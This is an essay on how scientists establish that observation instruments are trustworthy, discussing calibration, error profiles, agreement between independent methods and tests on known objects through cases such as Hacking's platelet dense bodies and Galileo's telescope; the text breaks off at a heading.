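# How scientists establish that an observation instrument is trustworthy

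## What it takes to trust an instrument

Scientists learn most of what they know about cells, atoms and distant stars through instruments. Philosophers of science and metrologists, who study measurement, both ask what justifies believing what an instrument shows. Laboratory researchers routinely face the same question when they have to decide whether a dark spot on an image is a discovery or a fault. The answer is often easy to find, as when someone who doubts a kitchen scale tests it with a one-kilogram weight.

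A new instrument is most useful when it shows something that no existing method can show, but that is also when its output is hardest to check. The electron microscope, for example, forms images with a beam of electrons instead of light. From the 1940s on, it gave biologists pictures of structures inside cells that were far too small for any light microscope to resolve, so nobody could look at the same structures in another way to see whether the pictures were right.

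When Galileo reported seeing mountains on the Moon through his telescope, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had put them there. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that the way to answer them was to aim the telescope at objects whose dimensions, distance and colour people already knew, and see how it distorted them. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* reconstructs and criticises this argument. Galileo's telescope did pass tests of this kind on objects such as towers. But the philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, points out that nobody had tested it on the landscape of the Moon, and that observations of the heavens might have differed in kind from observations on Earth. Martin Horky, one of Galileo's opponents, exploited this gap in the testing.

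Cummins drew a much harsher conclusion about a different source of evidence, philosophers' intuitions about imaginary cases. He argued that to calibrate a source, people need independent access to its target. For intuitions, the only such access would be a finished theory of the subject, and anyone who had that theory would no longer need the intuitions. So intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". Cummins did not mean this to count against telescopes, but the argument might apply to instruments too. If an instrument is the only way to learn about its target, there is nothing to check it against, and if there is another way, the instrument seems unnecessary.

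Irikefe objects that no ordinary source of evidence could pass on Cummins's terms, because Cummins also requires that the answers used in the test come from a source that doesn't itself need calibration. An ophthalmologist who tests a patient's sight with a letter chart relies on her own sight. If a colleague has tested her eyes, the same question comes up about the colleague's, and the chain eventually ends with someone whose eyes nobody has tested. Yet eye tests plainly work. The objection seems right, and it also suggests that the dilemma fails because independent access can be partial. Galileo could walk up to a tower, though not to a lunar mountain, and what he learned from the tower applied to the mountain to the extent that the telescope bends light from both in the same way. Trust in an instrument nearly always involves a step like this from cases that people can check to cases that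 they can't, and some of these steps are much better than others.

### Some terms

Here, *instrument* means any device or procedure that turns a state of its target into an output people read as information about that target. A thermometer, for example, turns the temperature of a bath into the length of a column of liquid. The definition is deliberately broad and includes the human eye, as well as a computer program that outputs information about how another program works. For an electron microscope, the procedure includes cutting, drying and staining the sample as well as imaging it with the electron beam.

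An *artifact* is a feature of the output that comes from the instrument or the sample preparation rather than from the original target. For example, flash photographs often show people with red pupils, although their pupils were not red before the flash. Such artifacts can be very regular, and another person using a camera of the same make will get the same red pupils.

*Reliability* is the proportion of an instrument's outputs that are correct, for a stated kind of question and under stated conditions. If a paper strip that changes colour in acid gives the right answer for 98 out of 100 clear household liquids, its reliability for those liquids is 98%. We can't use that figure to predict how reliable the strip will be in red wine, where the colour is hard to see.

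*Calibration* means setting or checking an instrument by its response to an input whose value is already known. The standard dictionary of measurement terms, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), divides calibration into two steps (definition reproduced in CFMetrologie's *What is a calibration?*). The calibrator first establishes how the instrument's indications relate to the values that measurement standards provide, with the uncertainties on both sides, and then uses that relation to get from an indication to a result. Suppose a thermometer reads 2°C in melting ice and 102°C in steam from boiling water at sea level. Its owner learns to subtract 2, and takes a reading of 39 to mean 37. But the owner has tested the thermometer only at 0 and 100, and is assuming that the error stays the same in between.

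### Why a reliability figure does not settle the matter

The philosopher Jonathan Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, argues that a source can deserve more or less trust than its reliability alone would justify. He illustrates this with two imaginary devices for telling acids from bases.

Suppose an instrument for telling acids from bases is right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Its users can still get a reliable answer by taking many readings of one sample and going with the majority, provided they know three things about the instrument. It doesn't use up the sample, so they can take as many readings as they like. Its errors are independent, meaning a wrong reading doesn't make the next one more likely to be wrong, even on the same sample. And it is unbiased, meaning it mistakes acids for bases as often as bases for acids.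 The probability that the majority is right is about 0.58 after 101 readings, 0.74 after 1,001, and 0.95 after roughly 6,760.

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, adding voters can make the majority as reliable as one likes. The expected lead of right readings over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the chance scatter in that lead grows only with the square root of the number. If each reading has a 51% chance of being right, the expected lead after 100 readings is 2 and the scatter is about 10, so the majority is often wrong. After 6,760 readings, the lead is about 135 and the scatter about 82.

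All of this depends on the extra knowledge. If the device gave the same answer every time for the same sample, seven thousand readings would give no more information than one. Bias is also a problem. Suppose the device is right on 61% of its readings of acids but only 41% of its readings of bases, which still averages 51% over equal numbers of each. It now reads "acid" 59% of the time on a base. With enough readings, the majority verdict will therefore almost always be "acid", whatever the sample, and its accuracy will fall to about 50%. Users who knew the two figures could instead call a sample an acid only when more than 60% of the readings were "acid". Given several thousand readings, they would usually be right. The device is 51% reliable in all these versions, but its users are justified in drawing different conclusions in each.

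Weinberg's other device is right 95% of the time for both acids and bases, but it always gives the same reading for the same sample. In a hypothetical test of 15 samples, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, hypotheses, one for each possible way of labelling the samples "acid" or "base". One hypothesis is true, and all are equally probable before the test. The device reads all 15 samples as acids, which only one hypothesis, H, predicted.

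H matches all 15 readings, but the true hypothesis is slightly more likely to be one that differs from them in one or two places. H is true only if the device made no errors, which has probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. The probability of exactly one error is 15 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.37, and the probability of exactly two is 105 × 0.05² × 0.95¹³, or about 0.13. The probability of one or two errors is therefore about 0.50.

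The readings were far from worthless. They raised H from one chance in 32,768 to nearly even, and made it 19 times as probable as any single rival. They also left 121 hypotheses, H and the 120 that involve one or two errors, with some 96% of the probability between them. Still, somebody who accepted H on this evidence would be wrong more often than right. Nor does the example need so many samples. If the threshold for accepting a hypothesis is a probability of 0.8, which Weinberg considers rather permissive, five samples are already too many, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. (Weinberg himself speaks of "five rival hypotheses" at this point, but the arithmetic fits five samples, which allow 32.)

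A reliable source can also mislead in a more familiar way, when its output conflicts with what people already have good reason to believe. Weinberg mentions an apparently well-conducted experiment that seemed to show extrasensory perception, against a mass of evidence to the contrary. The same problem can arise with the acid test. If only one sample in a thousand is an acid, a device that is right 95% of the time will read "acid" for about 50 bases and about one acid in every thousand samples. Fewer than 2% of its "acid" readings are then correct, even though 95% of all its readings are.

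Weinberg calls the missing knowledge the instrument's *error profile*, meaning what people know about which errors it makes, when it makes them, and whether they are independent of one another. The error profile affects both whether one should accept the data and what one should build on them. In *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, Weinberg borrows from statistics the rule that noisier data call for simpler curves, because a curve that passes through every point will follow the errors along with the facts.

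### Hopeful sources

Weinberg stipulates the error profiles of his two devices, but real investigators have to discover them, which can take a lot of work. Just distinguishing a device that is right 51% of the time from a fair coin takes about ten thousand readings on samples that somebody has already identified by other means. Such samples may not exist if the instrument is the only way to observe its target.

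Nine years earlier, *How to Challenge Intuitions Empirically Without Risking Skepticism* (Weinberg 2007) had proposed judging a source of evidence by what people can do about its errors, however many it makes. Weinberg calls a fallible source *hopeful* to the extent that its users have "the capacity to detect and correct its errors" (quoted in Szmuc 2012, *A New Hope for Philosophers’ Appeal to Intuition*). A source is *hopeless* if our practices lack an appropriate sensitivity to its errors and the means to correct them. Weinberg proposed the standard to argue against philosophers' reliance on intuition, but he thought people already apply it in ordinary perception and in the sciences, and it fits instruments at least as well as it fits intuitions. He names four signs of a hopeful source.

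He calls one of them *external corroboration*, and his example is the senses, which can support one another and are also supported by theoretical predictions about the world. Seeger, in *The Critique from Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes direct from indirect corroboration. Corroboration is direct when another source supports the same claim, as when I see a glass of wine and can also touch the glass and smell the wine. It is indirect when other work successfully builds on a method's results, as almost all of science builds on mathematics. Direct corroboration can make a claim much more probable. Suppose a second device, as reliable as the 95% device and with errors independent of the first's, also reads all 15 samples as acids. The probability of H then rises from 0.46 to about 0.96.

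*Internal coherence* is agreement "both within and across subjects", a phrase that Perrin's *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard* takes from Weinberg. For an instrument, this means agreement among its outputs over repeated readings and between different users and copies of the device. Weinberg's two devices are awkward cases for this criterion. Repeated readings from the 95% device always agree, so repetition cannot expose its mistakes. Two readings of the same sample by the 51% device agree only about half the time, but repetition can correct its errors.

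A practice has *detectability of margins*, or detectable margins, when it is sensitive to the conditions in which its source is less likely to give good results. In Weinberg's example, people in a dark room usually notice that they cannot see, and so they stop reporting colours with confidence. Perrin adds the examples of fog and dazzling brightness. Many instruments give no such sign. The acid tests print "acid" or "base" in the same way whether or not the sample suits them, so their users have to learn the limits from another source.

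The remaining mark is *theoretical illumination*, or theoretical understanding, which is an account of how the source works. Szmuc takes Weinberg to require at least the beginnings of a theory, but not a complete one, which would be asking too much. Even a little theory helps. Someone who knows that red pupils come from the flash lighting up the back of the eye can predict which photographs will have them, discount them, and get rid of them by moving the flash away from the lens.

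Commentators disagree about how many of the marks a source needs. Perrin presents every mark as necessary for a source to be hopeful, and he objects that people rightly trusted their eyes long before anybody had a theory of vision. On Seeger's reading, a source is hopeful if it meets all or most of the marks to a sufficient degree, and clearly hopeless only if it meets none. Seeger's reading fits better with Weinberg's definition, which makes hopefulness a matter of degree, and it makes Perrin's example much less of a problem. But "most" and "sufficient" are imprecise, and a source with three of the marks might still make, undetected, the one kind of error that matters for the question at hand.

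Weinberg adds that hopefulness often comes less from the source itself than "from the particular practices of using it". Suppose two laboratories own identical thermometers. One laboratory puts its thermometer in melting ice every month, records the reading, and compares it with the thermometer next door. The other just reads off the temperature. The two thermometers may be equally reliable, but only the first laboratory is likely to find out if its thermometer starts to drift. Judging whether an electron microscope is trustworthy therefore requires asking what its users do when two of its pictures disagree, or when a picture surprises them.

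Five kinds of evidence can therefore justify trust in an instrument: agreement with independent methods, tests on objects whose structure is already known, consistency among the instrument's own results, outputs that reveal when it is failing, and an understanding of how it works. Tests on known objects are strictly a form of external corroboration, but they raise Galileo's difficulty about towers and craters in a way that the other forms do not. Each kind of evidence should be judged by which errors it would catch and which it would miss. Repeated readings would catch the random slips of the 51% device but miss every mistake of the 95% device. A second method might catch both kinds of error if it does not go wrong in the same places as the first, but agreement between the two methods does not by itself show that they go wrong in different places.

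## Agreement between independent methods

Two methods that agree may both be wrong in the same way. In *Microscopes* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking gives the best-known argument that this can be very improbable, drawing on his first experience in a laboratory.

### Dots in blood platelets

Platelets are small cell fragments that help blood clot. Under a low-power electron microscope they show small dots, even without staining, which biologists call dense bodies because they are dense to electrons. The dots move about and vary in density as cells develop and in disease, so biologists guessed that they might do something important in the blood. But the electron microscope could also have been producing the dots.

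The obvious test was to look for the dots with an instrument that works quite differently. This was fairly easy for these dots, because an electron microscope at low power shows about as much detail as a light microscope at high power.

The experimenters fixed slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid whose squares are marked with capital letters. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope and picked out specimens in which the dots formed a striking pattern. They then treated those specimens with a fluorescent stain and photographed them again with a fluorescence microscope, which records only light that the sample re-emits at a different wavelength from the light shining on it. They used the letters to return to the same squares, where they found the same dots in the same arrangement, with the same cell structure around them.

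Hacking thought that electrons passing through a slice and a stain re-emitting light have virtually nothing in common. He thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if the two processes kept producing identical patterns that corresponded to nothing in the cell. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected the experiment to prove that the dots were artifacts, but he knew he was wrong five minutes after examining the finished pictures.

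The agreement matters a great deal because the pictures matched on a pattern of dots. Suppose a slice has 100 places where a dot could appear, and each microscope scatters five spurious dots among them at random. There are about 75 million ways to place five dots, so the second picture would match the first about once in 75 million attempts. Chance cannot explain a match like that, but a common cause might. If slicing or fixing the platelets had made some of their contents clump together, both pictures would show the clumps in the same places, because the clumps would have been in the slice before it went under either microscope. Hacking rightly concludes only that the dots are not an artifact of the electron microscope.

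Hacking also kept the argument apart from a much more ambitious one made by scientific realists, who hold that a theory's success is a reason to believe in the unobservable things it describes. They often say that it would be a cosmic accident if a false theory predicted so many phenomena correctly. Hacking's argument doesn't need a theory of what dense bodies are, because "dense body" means only something that shows up as dense under the electron microscope. Realists are also arguing against the view that an entity is a useful fiction, whereas everyone in the laboratory agrees that there are dots on the photograph, and the question is whether they come from the specimen or from the apparatus.

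Hacking also denies that he is inferring the best explanation of the pictures, because saying that some unknown kind of thing is responsible for the dots hardly explains them. This is the least convincing of his distinctions. Anyone who uses the argument has to compare how probable the matching pictures would be with and without real dots in the specimen, and that comparison is much of what people mean by inference to the best explanation. Still, he is right that the argument is local, since someone could accept it for dense bodies and remain undecided about quarks.

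Hacking also did not think that agreement was conclusive. If dark patches on a hot road stay in the same place when we look from several angles, we conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage, and occasionally we are wrong. We also learn little from agreement about what the thing is. In 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene, but the molecular biologist G. S. Stent later remarked that the title made no sense because people knew so little about genes at the time. Biologists had to use chemistry to find out what dense bodies are made of.

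Looking was only part of what convinced Hacking. He advises, "Don't just peer: interfere," and gives the example of microinjection. A biologist pushes a fine glass needle through the wall of a cell, turns a screw on a plunger large enough to handle, and watches fluid ooze from the tip of the needle inside. Hacking, inept by his own account, burst the cell. The experimenter chooses where and when the change will happen, whereas a flaw in the lens would have been there before the needle arrived and would not burst when someone pressed too hard. The evidence isn't wholly separate, because the experimenter watches the needle through the same microscope, but operating the plunger gives independent information about what should be happening at the tip.

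### How much a second report adds

Suppose the probability that cells contain a certain structure is 0.2 before any test. Each of two methods reports the structure 90% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. After one positive report, the probability that the structure is present is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82.

If the methods err independently, both will report an absent structure only 0.05², or 0.25%, of the time. Two positive reports then give

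0.2 × 0.9² / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.05²) = 0.162 / 0.164 ≈ 0.99.

Now suppose that a fault in preparing the samples, present 3% of the time, makes both methods report a structure that isn't there. Each method's overall false-positive rate is still 5%, so anyone who tested the methods separately would notice no difference. The fault accounts for three of the five percentage points. For the other two, each method must err on its own in about 2.06% of the samples without the fault. The probability that both report an absent structure is therefore 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206², or about 0.0304, which is twelve times what it was. Two positive reports now give

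0.162 / (0.162 + 0.8 × 0.0304) ≈ 0.87.

The second report raised the probability from 0.82 to 0.87, when it could have raised it to 0.99. A positive report from a third method with the same fault lowers the probability very slightly, to 0.86, because at least one of three methods will quite often miss a real structure, while the fault produces three positive reports every time. A positive report from a third method with the same error rates but a different way of preparing the sample would raise the probability to 0.99.

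Philosophers call a result *robust* when several methods that are at least partly independent of one another all produce it. The methods can involve different instruments, senses, measurements or mathematical models. William Wimsatt popularized the term in philosophy of science with a 1981 paper, and *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) uses his definition. Scientists value robustness, and reviewers often hold up a paper until it includes a second line of evidence.

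Wimsatt supported relying on agreement between independent methods with a simple calculation, which Schupbach (2018) reproduces in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. If each of *n* methods independently misleads with probability *p*, they all mislead together with probability *pⁿ*. Three methods that each err one time in twenty would all err together only once in 8,000 times. The calculation is correct, but it assumes independence, and methods that share a fault can all err together more often than this.

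### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach doubts that scientists are really after independence. His main case begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen granules of *Clarkia pulchella* kept moving about in water. Brown ruled out currents and evaporation. He suspected the granules' unusual size and shape, but then found the same motion in pollen of other shapes. To test whether the cause was some vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved as well. Later physicists varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin thought the evidence forced the conclusion that movements within the liquid itself caused the motion.

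These experiments were alike in most respects. The tests on pollen and on stone dust both used water, so if something about water had misled Brown in one, it would probably have misled him in the other. Although their errors were far from independent, each experiment still provided the support the argument needed. On Schupbach's account, this is because each could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. A new detection helps if the favoured hypothesis would strongly explain it and a remaining rival would strongly explain a failure to detect anything.

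For example, suppose that after the pollen experiments the probability that the liquid causes the motion is 0.5, the probability of a vital force is 0.3, and all other explanations together have probability 0.2. If a vital force causes the motion, stone dust should stay still. Brown sees it move, which eliminates the vital force. Even if the remaining explanations predicted the movement equally well, the probability of the liquid hypothesis would rise to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The size of the increase depends on how plausible the eliminated explanation was. If the vital force had begun with a probability of only 0.02, eliminating it would have raised the liquid hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.51.

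Schupbach's account also fits the dense bodies. If the electron beam had created them, they should have been missing from the fluorescence picture, so the match rules out that explanation. The match doesn't rule out the slicing as their source, because the pictures should have matched in that case too. To rule that out, biologists would have to prepare platelets differently and look again, much as they later varied the preparation of bacteria to test whether the mesosome, a supposed membrane structure, was real.

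This seems closer to how experimenters choose their next test than a general demand for independence. Its weakness is that nobody can design an experiment to eliminate an explanation that nobody has thought of. In the example, such explanations are included in the remaining 0.2. That weakness is a reason to keep preferring methods that differ in many ways at once, as electron and fluorescence microscopy do, because a very different method may happen to remove a source of error that no one suspected.

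### When varied evidence helps less

The *variety-of-evidence thesis* is the claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to it using a model of unreliable instruments. They described the model in a preprint, Hartmann and Bovens (2001), *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, and later in a book.

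*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) gives a simplified version of the model. An instrument is reliable with probability *r*, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose that *r*, *a* and the initial probability of the hypothesis are all 0.2. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.36. A second positive report raises it to 0.56 if it comes from another instrument whose reliability is independent of the first's, but to 0.64 if it comes from the same instrument.

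Repetition does better here because it tests the instrument. A randomiser that gives a "yes" only a fifth of the time would probably not give two in a row, so the repeated report makes it more likely that the instrument is reliable, and a reliable instrument is right. Two instruments are better than one only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than 0.5, and in the example it is 0.64. With a more trustworthy instrument, the usual advice to use two holds. If *r* is 0.8, two instruments give a probability of 0.99, and one instrument used twice gives 0.96.

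Claveau objects that suspect instruments in science rarely behave like randomisers. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration measured neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, apparently travelling faster than light. Getting the same speed again with the same equipment would not have convinced physicists, because any fault in the first measurement would have recurred in the second. They wanted a measurement from another group, and ICARUS could provide a partly independent one because it used the same neutrino beam but a different detector. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's equipment.

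Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with an instrument that has a fixed bias and always gives the same answer. With the same numbers as before, the probability of the hypothesis stays at 0.36 however often this one instrument repeats its report, while two independent instruments still raise it to 0.56. In this version, fully independent instruments always support the hypothesis more strongly than fully dependent ones. Exceptions return when Claveau allows for degrees of independence, but only if a source's chance of being reliable is below about 0.18. Landes (2021) rejects even these exceptions, arguing that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that the exceptions disappear under a better one.

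In all these models, an unreliable instrument's reports are unrelated to the truth, but real biases are often milder. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes compare a set-up that makes only random errors with one that may be biased towards positive reports but still responds to the facts. Whether it is better to repeat one set-up or to use two depends only on whether the bias raises or lowers the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. Suppose an unbiased set-up detects 80% of real structures and reports 5% of absent ones, a ratio of 16. A biased set-up that detected every real structure would have a higher ratio if it reported fewer than 6.25% of absent ones. Two positive reports from one set-up would then confirm more than one from each of two set-ups, because the biased set-up would be the better detector and it would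 do no harm if both reports came from it.

The usual worry about a microscope is a regular artifact, which appears in every picture of a sample prepared the same way. A method that produces such artifacts is much more like Claveau's biased source than a randomiser, so these exceptions give microscopists little reason to repeat a picture when they could use another method.

### Van Fraassen's rainbows

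The philosopher Bas van Fraassen denies that anyone is obliged to treat pictures as evidence about things nobody can see, as everything so far has assumed. He defends constructive empiricism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes as the view that science aims at truth only about the observable parts of the world. On this view, accepting a theory means believing only that it gets those parts right. "Observable" here means perceptible without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable because we could go there and look at them, but a blood platelet is not.

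In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) argues that we can think of microscopes as engines that create new things for us to see, rather than as windows onto an invisible world. He compares their images to rainbows. A rainbow is not private, as a dream is, since cameras record it too, and it always appears at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun. But two people standing apart see it in different places, and there is no coloured arch in the sky. Van Fraassen calls such images "public hallucinations".

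He counts reflections among them, although a reflection is a picture of something real. We know this because we can look from a tree's reflection in water to the tree itself and check how the two correspond. With a microscope, he says, we only postulate a similar correspondence. He claims that a reasonable person can use microscope images and require theories to account for them while remaining agnostic about what, if anything, they depict.

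Van Fraassen answered the argument from coincidence in 1985. Larraín (2024), in *Should We Believe in Cells, or Just Remain Agnostic about Them*, reports two replies he made. One is that scientists may have adjusted the second microscope until its images agreed with those of the first, so the match is no coincidence. The other is that similar instruments will naturally produce similar images of the same object, whether or not the images resemble it.

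The reply about adjustment must be true of some instruments. Makers tune new equipment on familiar samples, and a researcher may abandon a stain that doesn't show what everyone expects. Hacking mentions that dense bodies don't appear under every technique. If someone had tried twenty stains and published the one that matched, the match would be much weaker evidence. But people can find out whether this happened. In Hacking's case, the person running the experiment expected a mismatch, and it is hard to see how tuning a microscope on other samples could put the dots in the right places in square P.

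If one object produces both images, as van Fraassen's reply allows, then the dots come from the specimen and not from either microscope, which is what Hacking wanted to show. Van Fraassen still doesn't accept that something in the specimen has the shape and arrangement the pictures suggest. Agreement between the two pictures doesn't establish this if both methods distort the object in the same way.

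Intervening on something under a microscope sometimes has effects that are visible to the naked eye. Larraín describes an example by Chihara and Chihara involving the mite *Histiostoma laboratorium*, which is just visible but whose legs can be seen only with a microscope. If someone removes the legs under a dissecting microscope, anyone can see with the naked eye that the mite stops moving. A constructive empiricist can accept this regularity without believing in the legs, but then has to describe the operation as whatever looks, under a microscope, like removing them.

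Larraín adds his own argument, which starts with cells large enough to see unaided. These divide into smaller and smaller cells until they are too small to see, but through the microscope the invisible cells look like the visible ones. He reasons that the images of the large cells show something real and that resemblance carries over from one step to the next, so the images of the small cells show something real too. However, resemblance does not carry over reliably. In a long row of grey tiles, each may look like its neighbour although the first is nearly white and the last nearly black. The argument works better as an ordinary extrapolation, because nothing suggests that a microscope becomes unreliable at the size where human eyesight fails.

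Feser (2026) raises a different objection in *Van Fraassen on microscopy*, arguing that looking at a cell through a microscope is like looking at books through spectacles, where we see the books and not an image of them. This is plausible for a simple light microscope but less so for an electron microscope, whose users look at a photograph or a screen. Van Fraassen says he would be content if people accepted his view for electron microscopes alone. Feser also argues that if microscope images are copies, as reflections are, they must be copies of something. But on Larraín's reading, van Fraassen leaves open whether they are copies.

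The disagreement may have more to do with inference in general than with microscopes. Norton (2023), in *Constructive Empiricism*, traces van Fraassen's position to a thorough scepticism about learning from experience by induction. Someone who tests a thermometer at two temperatures and trusts it between them has already gone beyond what she checked. If that is reasonable, it is hard to say why a similar step should become optional when the object is too small to see. Van Fraassen would answer that how far we go beyond our evidence is always partly up to us. This is hard to refute as a claim about what people can doubt without contradicting themselves, but it doesn't help a biologist who wants to know whether a particular spot comes from the stain. Someone agnostic about cells still has to separate the images that persist when the technique changes from those that don't, because the two kinds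 require different theories.

### When methods disagree

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga's objections are more troublesome in practice. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga 2009) defines robustness as support for a hypothesis from several techniques with independent background assumptions. Stegenga doesn't deny that such support is valuable when scientists can get it, but methods often conflict, and a principle about agreement then gives no guidance. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) quotes him as calling robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because different kinds of evidence cannot be combined coherently.

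Scientists can combine conflicting results without difficulty if they know the methods' error rates. Suppose the two methods from before, each with a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate, make independent errors. If only one detects the structure, the probability that it is present is 0.32, a little above the original 0.2. If the method that did not detect it finds only 30% of real structures, the probability is 0.77, because a negative result from that method is much weaker evidence of absence. For the same reason, the failure of some techniques to show dense bodies need not count heavily against their existence. A stain that binds to something else will not show them even if they are present.

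Researchers seldom have such figures, though. They may have a photograph, a chemical measurement and a count of cells, with no agreed way to weigh them against one another, and counting the methods on each side would be a mistake. Stegenga's objection is strong in these cases. The best answer to it is in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, where Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that the point of using several methods is to control for the likely errors of each. On this view a conflict is also informative, because it shows that at least one procedure has an error nobody has yet allowed for. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* similarly treats robustness as an aim of inquiry, so that a conflict is a reason to continue. This weakens the original claim somewhat, because agreement can justify trust in a result but aiming for agreement cannot. Researchers may spend years finding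 out which of two methods is wrong.

Stegenga's other objection is that independence is hard to establish. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods whose results are probabilistically independent. Different materials or theories are not enough, though people tend to assume they are. Several lines of evidence that differ in this way can even confirm a hypothesis less together than each does alone. Electron transmission and fluorescence are as different as Hacking says, but a fault in the slices could still affect both pictures.

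If the accounts given by Schupbach and by Kuorikoski and Marchionni are right, experimenters need to show only that two methods do not share the particular errors that could explain the result away, not that the methods are independent in every respect. People who know how a sample was prepared can often judge this, and sometimes they can measure it. Suppose the two methods in the calculation are tried on 1,000 samples known to lack the structure. If their errors are independent, both methods should report the structure in the same two or three samples. If they share the preparation fault, both will report it in the same 30 or so. The difference would be easy to see, but the test requires 1,000 samples whose contents are not in doubt.

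## Tests on objects whose structure is already known

Samples with known contents can also show how well a single instrument works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, a device that sorts light by wavelength. Hydrogen emits light at a well-known set of wavelengths, the Balmer series. If the spectrometer shows this series correctly, we have more reason to believe its results for a substance that nobody has studied.

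This inference assumes that the instrument works the same way on known and unknown objects, at least in the respects that could cause errors. That is easy to accept for the spectrometer, because light of a given wavelength is the same whatever emitted it, but it was much harder to accept for Galileo's telescope.

### From towers to the sky

In August 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up the bell tower of St Mark's and showed them ships that they could not see with the naked eye until about two hours later. In Rome in 1611, guests on a hill used his telescope to read an inscription on the Lateran palace, across the city. Anyone could check these observations by waiting for the ships or walking to the palace, and the telescope had shown what was there.

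Horky tried Galileo's telescope in Bologna in 1610 and told the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on earthly things but deceived people in the sky, where it showed some single stars as double. Many scholars believed that the heavens were made of a different kind of matter from anything on Earth. The telescope also seemed to work differently on the sky, where it made the Moon and Jupiter look much larger but hardly enlarged the stars. Galileo explained that glare makes stars look too big to the naked eye and that the telescope removes the glare. He was roughly right, but a sceptic could reasonably have taken this for an excuse.

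Testing the telescope on more towers would not have added much confidence in its reports about the Moon. Suppose a cautious senator thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the telescope works in the sky as it does on Earth. If it does, it is right 99% of the time, and if it doesn't, it is right half the time. The probability that a report about the Moon is correct is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.84. If tests on thousands more towers raised the 99% to 99.9%, that probability would rise only to 0.85. Evidence that instead raised the 0.7 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.94.

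A few known objects in the sky could provide such evidence. Everyone could see the large dark patches on the Moon, and the telescope showed them in the right places. According to Hacking's *Microscopes*, a very few people can apparently see Jupiter's moons without an instrument, though Galileo had no such witness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia adds an argument from the behaviour of Jupiter's moons. An early telescope might well have produced false spots of light, but it is hard to see how it could have produced spots that eclipsed one another and moved like a small planetary system. The moons also obey Kepler's third law, by which the cube of an orbit's size is proportional to the square of the time taken to complete it. The orbit of Callisto, the outermost of the four moons Galileo saw, is 4.46 times as wide as that of Io, the innermost, and takes 9.43 times as long. The cube of the first number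 and the square of the second are both about 89. This argument doesn't need an object whose structure is already known. But once someone accepts that the telescope works on Jupiter, Horky's reason for distrusting it on the Moon is much weaker.

### A grid drawn large and made small

Hacking proposes testing microscopes on a known object that has been shrunk, since nobody can shrink to the size of a cell to look at it directly. His example is the metal grid that held the platelet slices. The makers draw a large grid in pen and ink with a letter at the corner of each square, reduce the drawing photographically, and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the hand-drawn letters. Hacking concludes that the microscope shows the disc as it is, because people gave it that structure.

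Hacking says that the process of shrinking the grid is reliable "because we can check the results with the microscope". This looks circular, since the grid is our reason for trusting the microscope.

The circularity is less damaging than it looks, because the makers know the original drawing independently of the reduction and the microscope. If the reduction had scrambled the letters, a microscope would be very unlikely to restore them. If each of ten squares showed a random letter, the chance that all ten would match the drawing is one in 26¹⁰, or about one in 140 trillion. The makers can also check the early stages of the reduction by eye, while the letters are still large enough to read.

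The result could look right even if both steps were wrong. Photographic reduction is much like a light microscope working backwards. If a lens squeezes the edges of the picture while shrinking it, a similar lens may stretch them again while magnifying it, and the viewer will see a perfect grid although the one on the disc is distorted. Hacking answers that a dozen kinds of microscope, working on unrelated principles, all show the same letters. An electron microscope would not correct a distortion that came from a glass lens. His argument therefore depends partly on the argument from coincidence, but it adds a comparison with the original drawing. With dense bodies, people could only compare the two pictures with each other.

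The grid tests how a microscope forms an image of flat, hard metal. A cell is soft and mostly transparent, and a biologist may have to fix, slice and stain it before anything shows up. A perfect image of the grid is not evidence that the stain has left the cell intact. The grid also does not test how the microscope images details finer than the letters.

In the 1870s the physicist Ernst Abbe developed a new theory of how microscopes form images, using the fine parallel lines on diatoms, which are tiny sea organisms, and even more regular artificial gratings. Hacking quotes a standard American textbook in which the objection still appeared in 1941 that ordinary use of the microscope "never involves the conditions realized in these experiments". He regards this as stubbornness, and he is right about Abbe's theory, but the objection is a good general caution about test objects. The same doubt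 arises over neural networks that people build with known contents to test interpretability tools.

### Weber's bars

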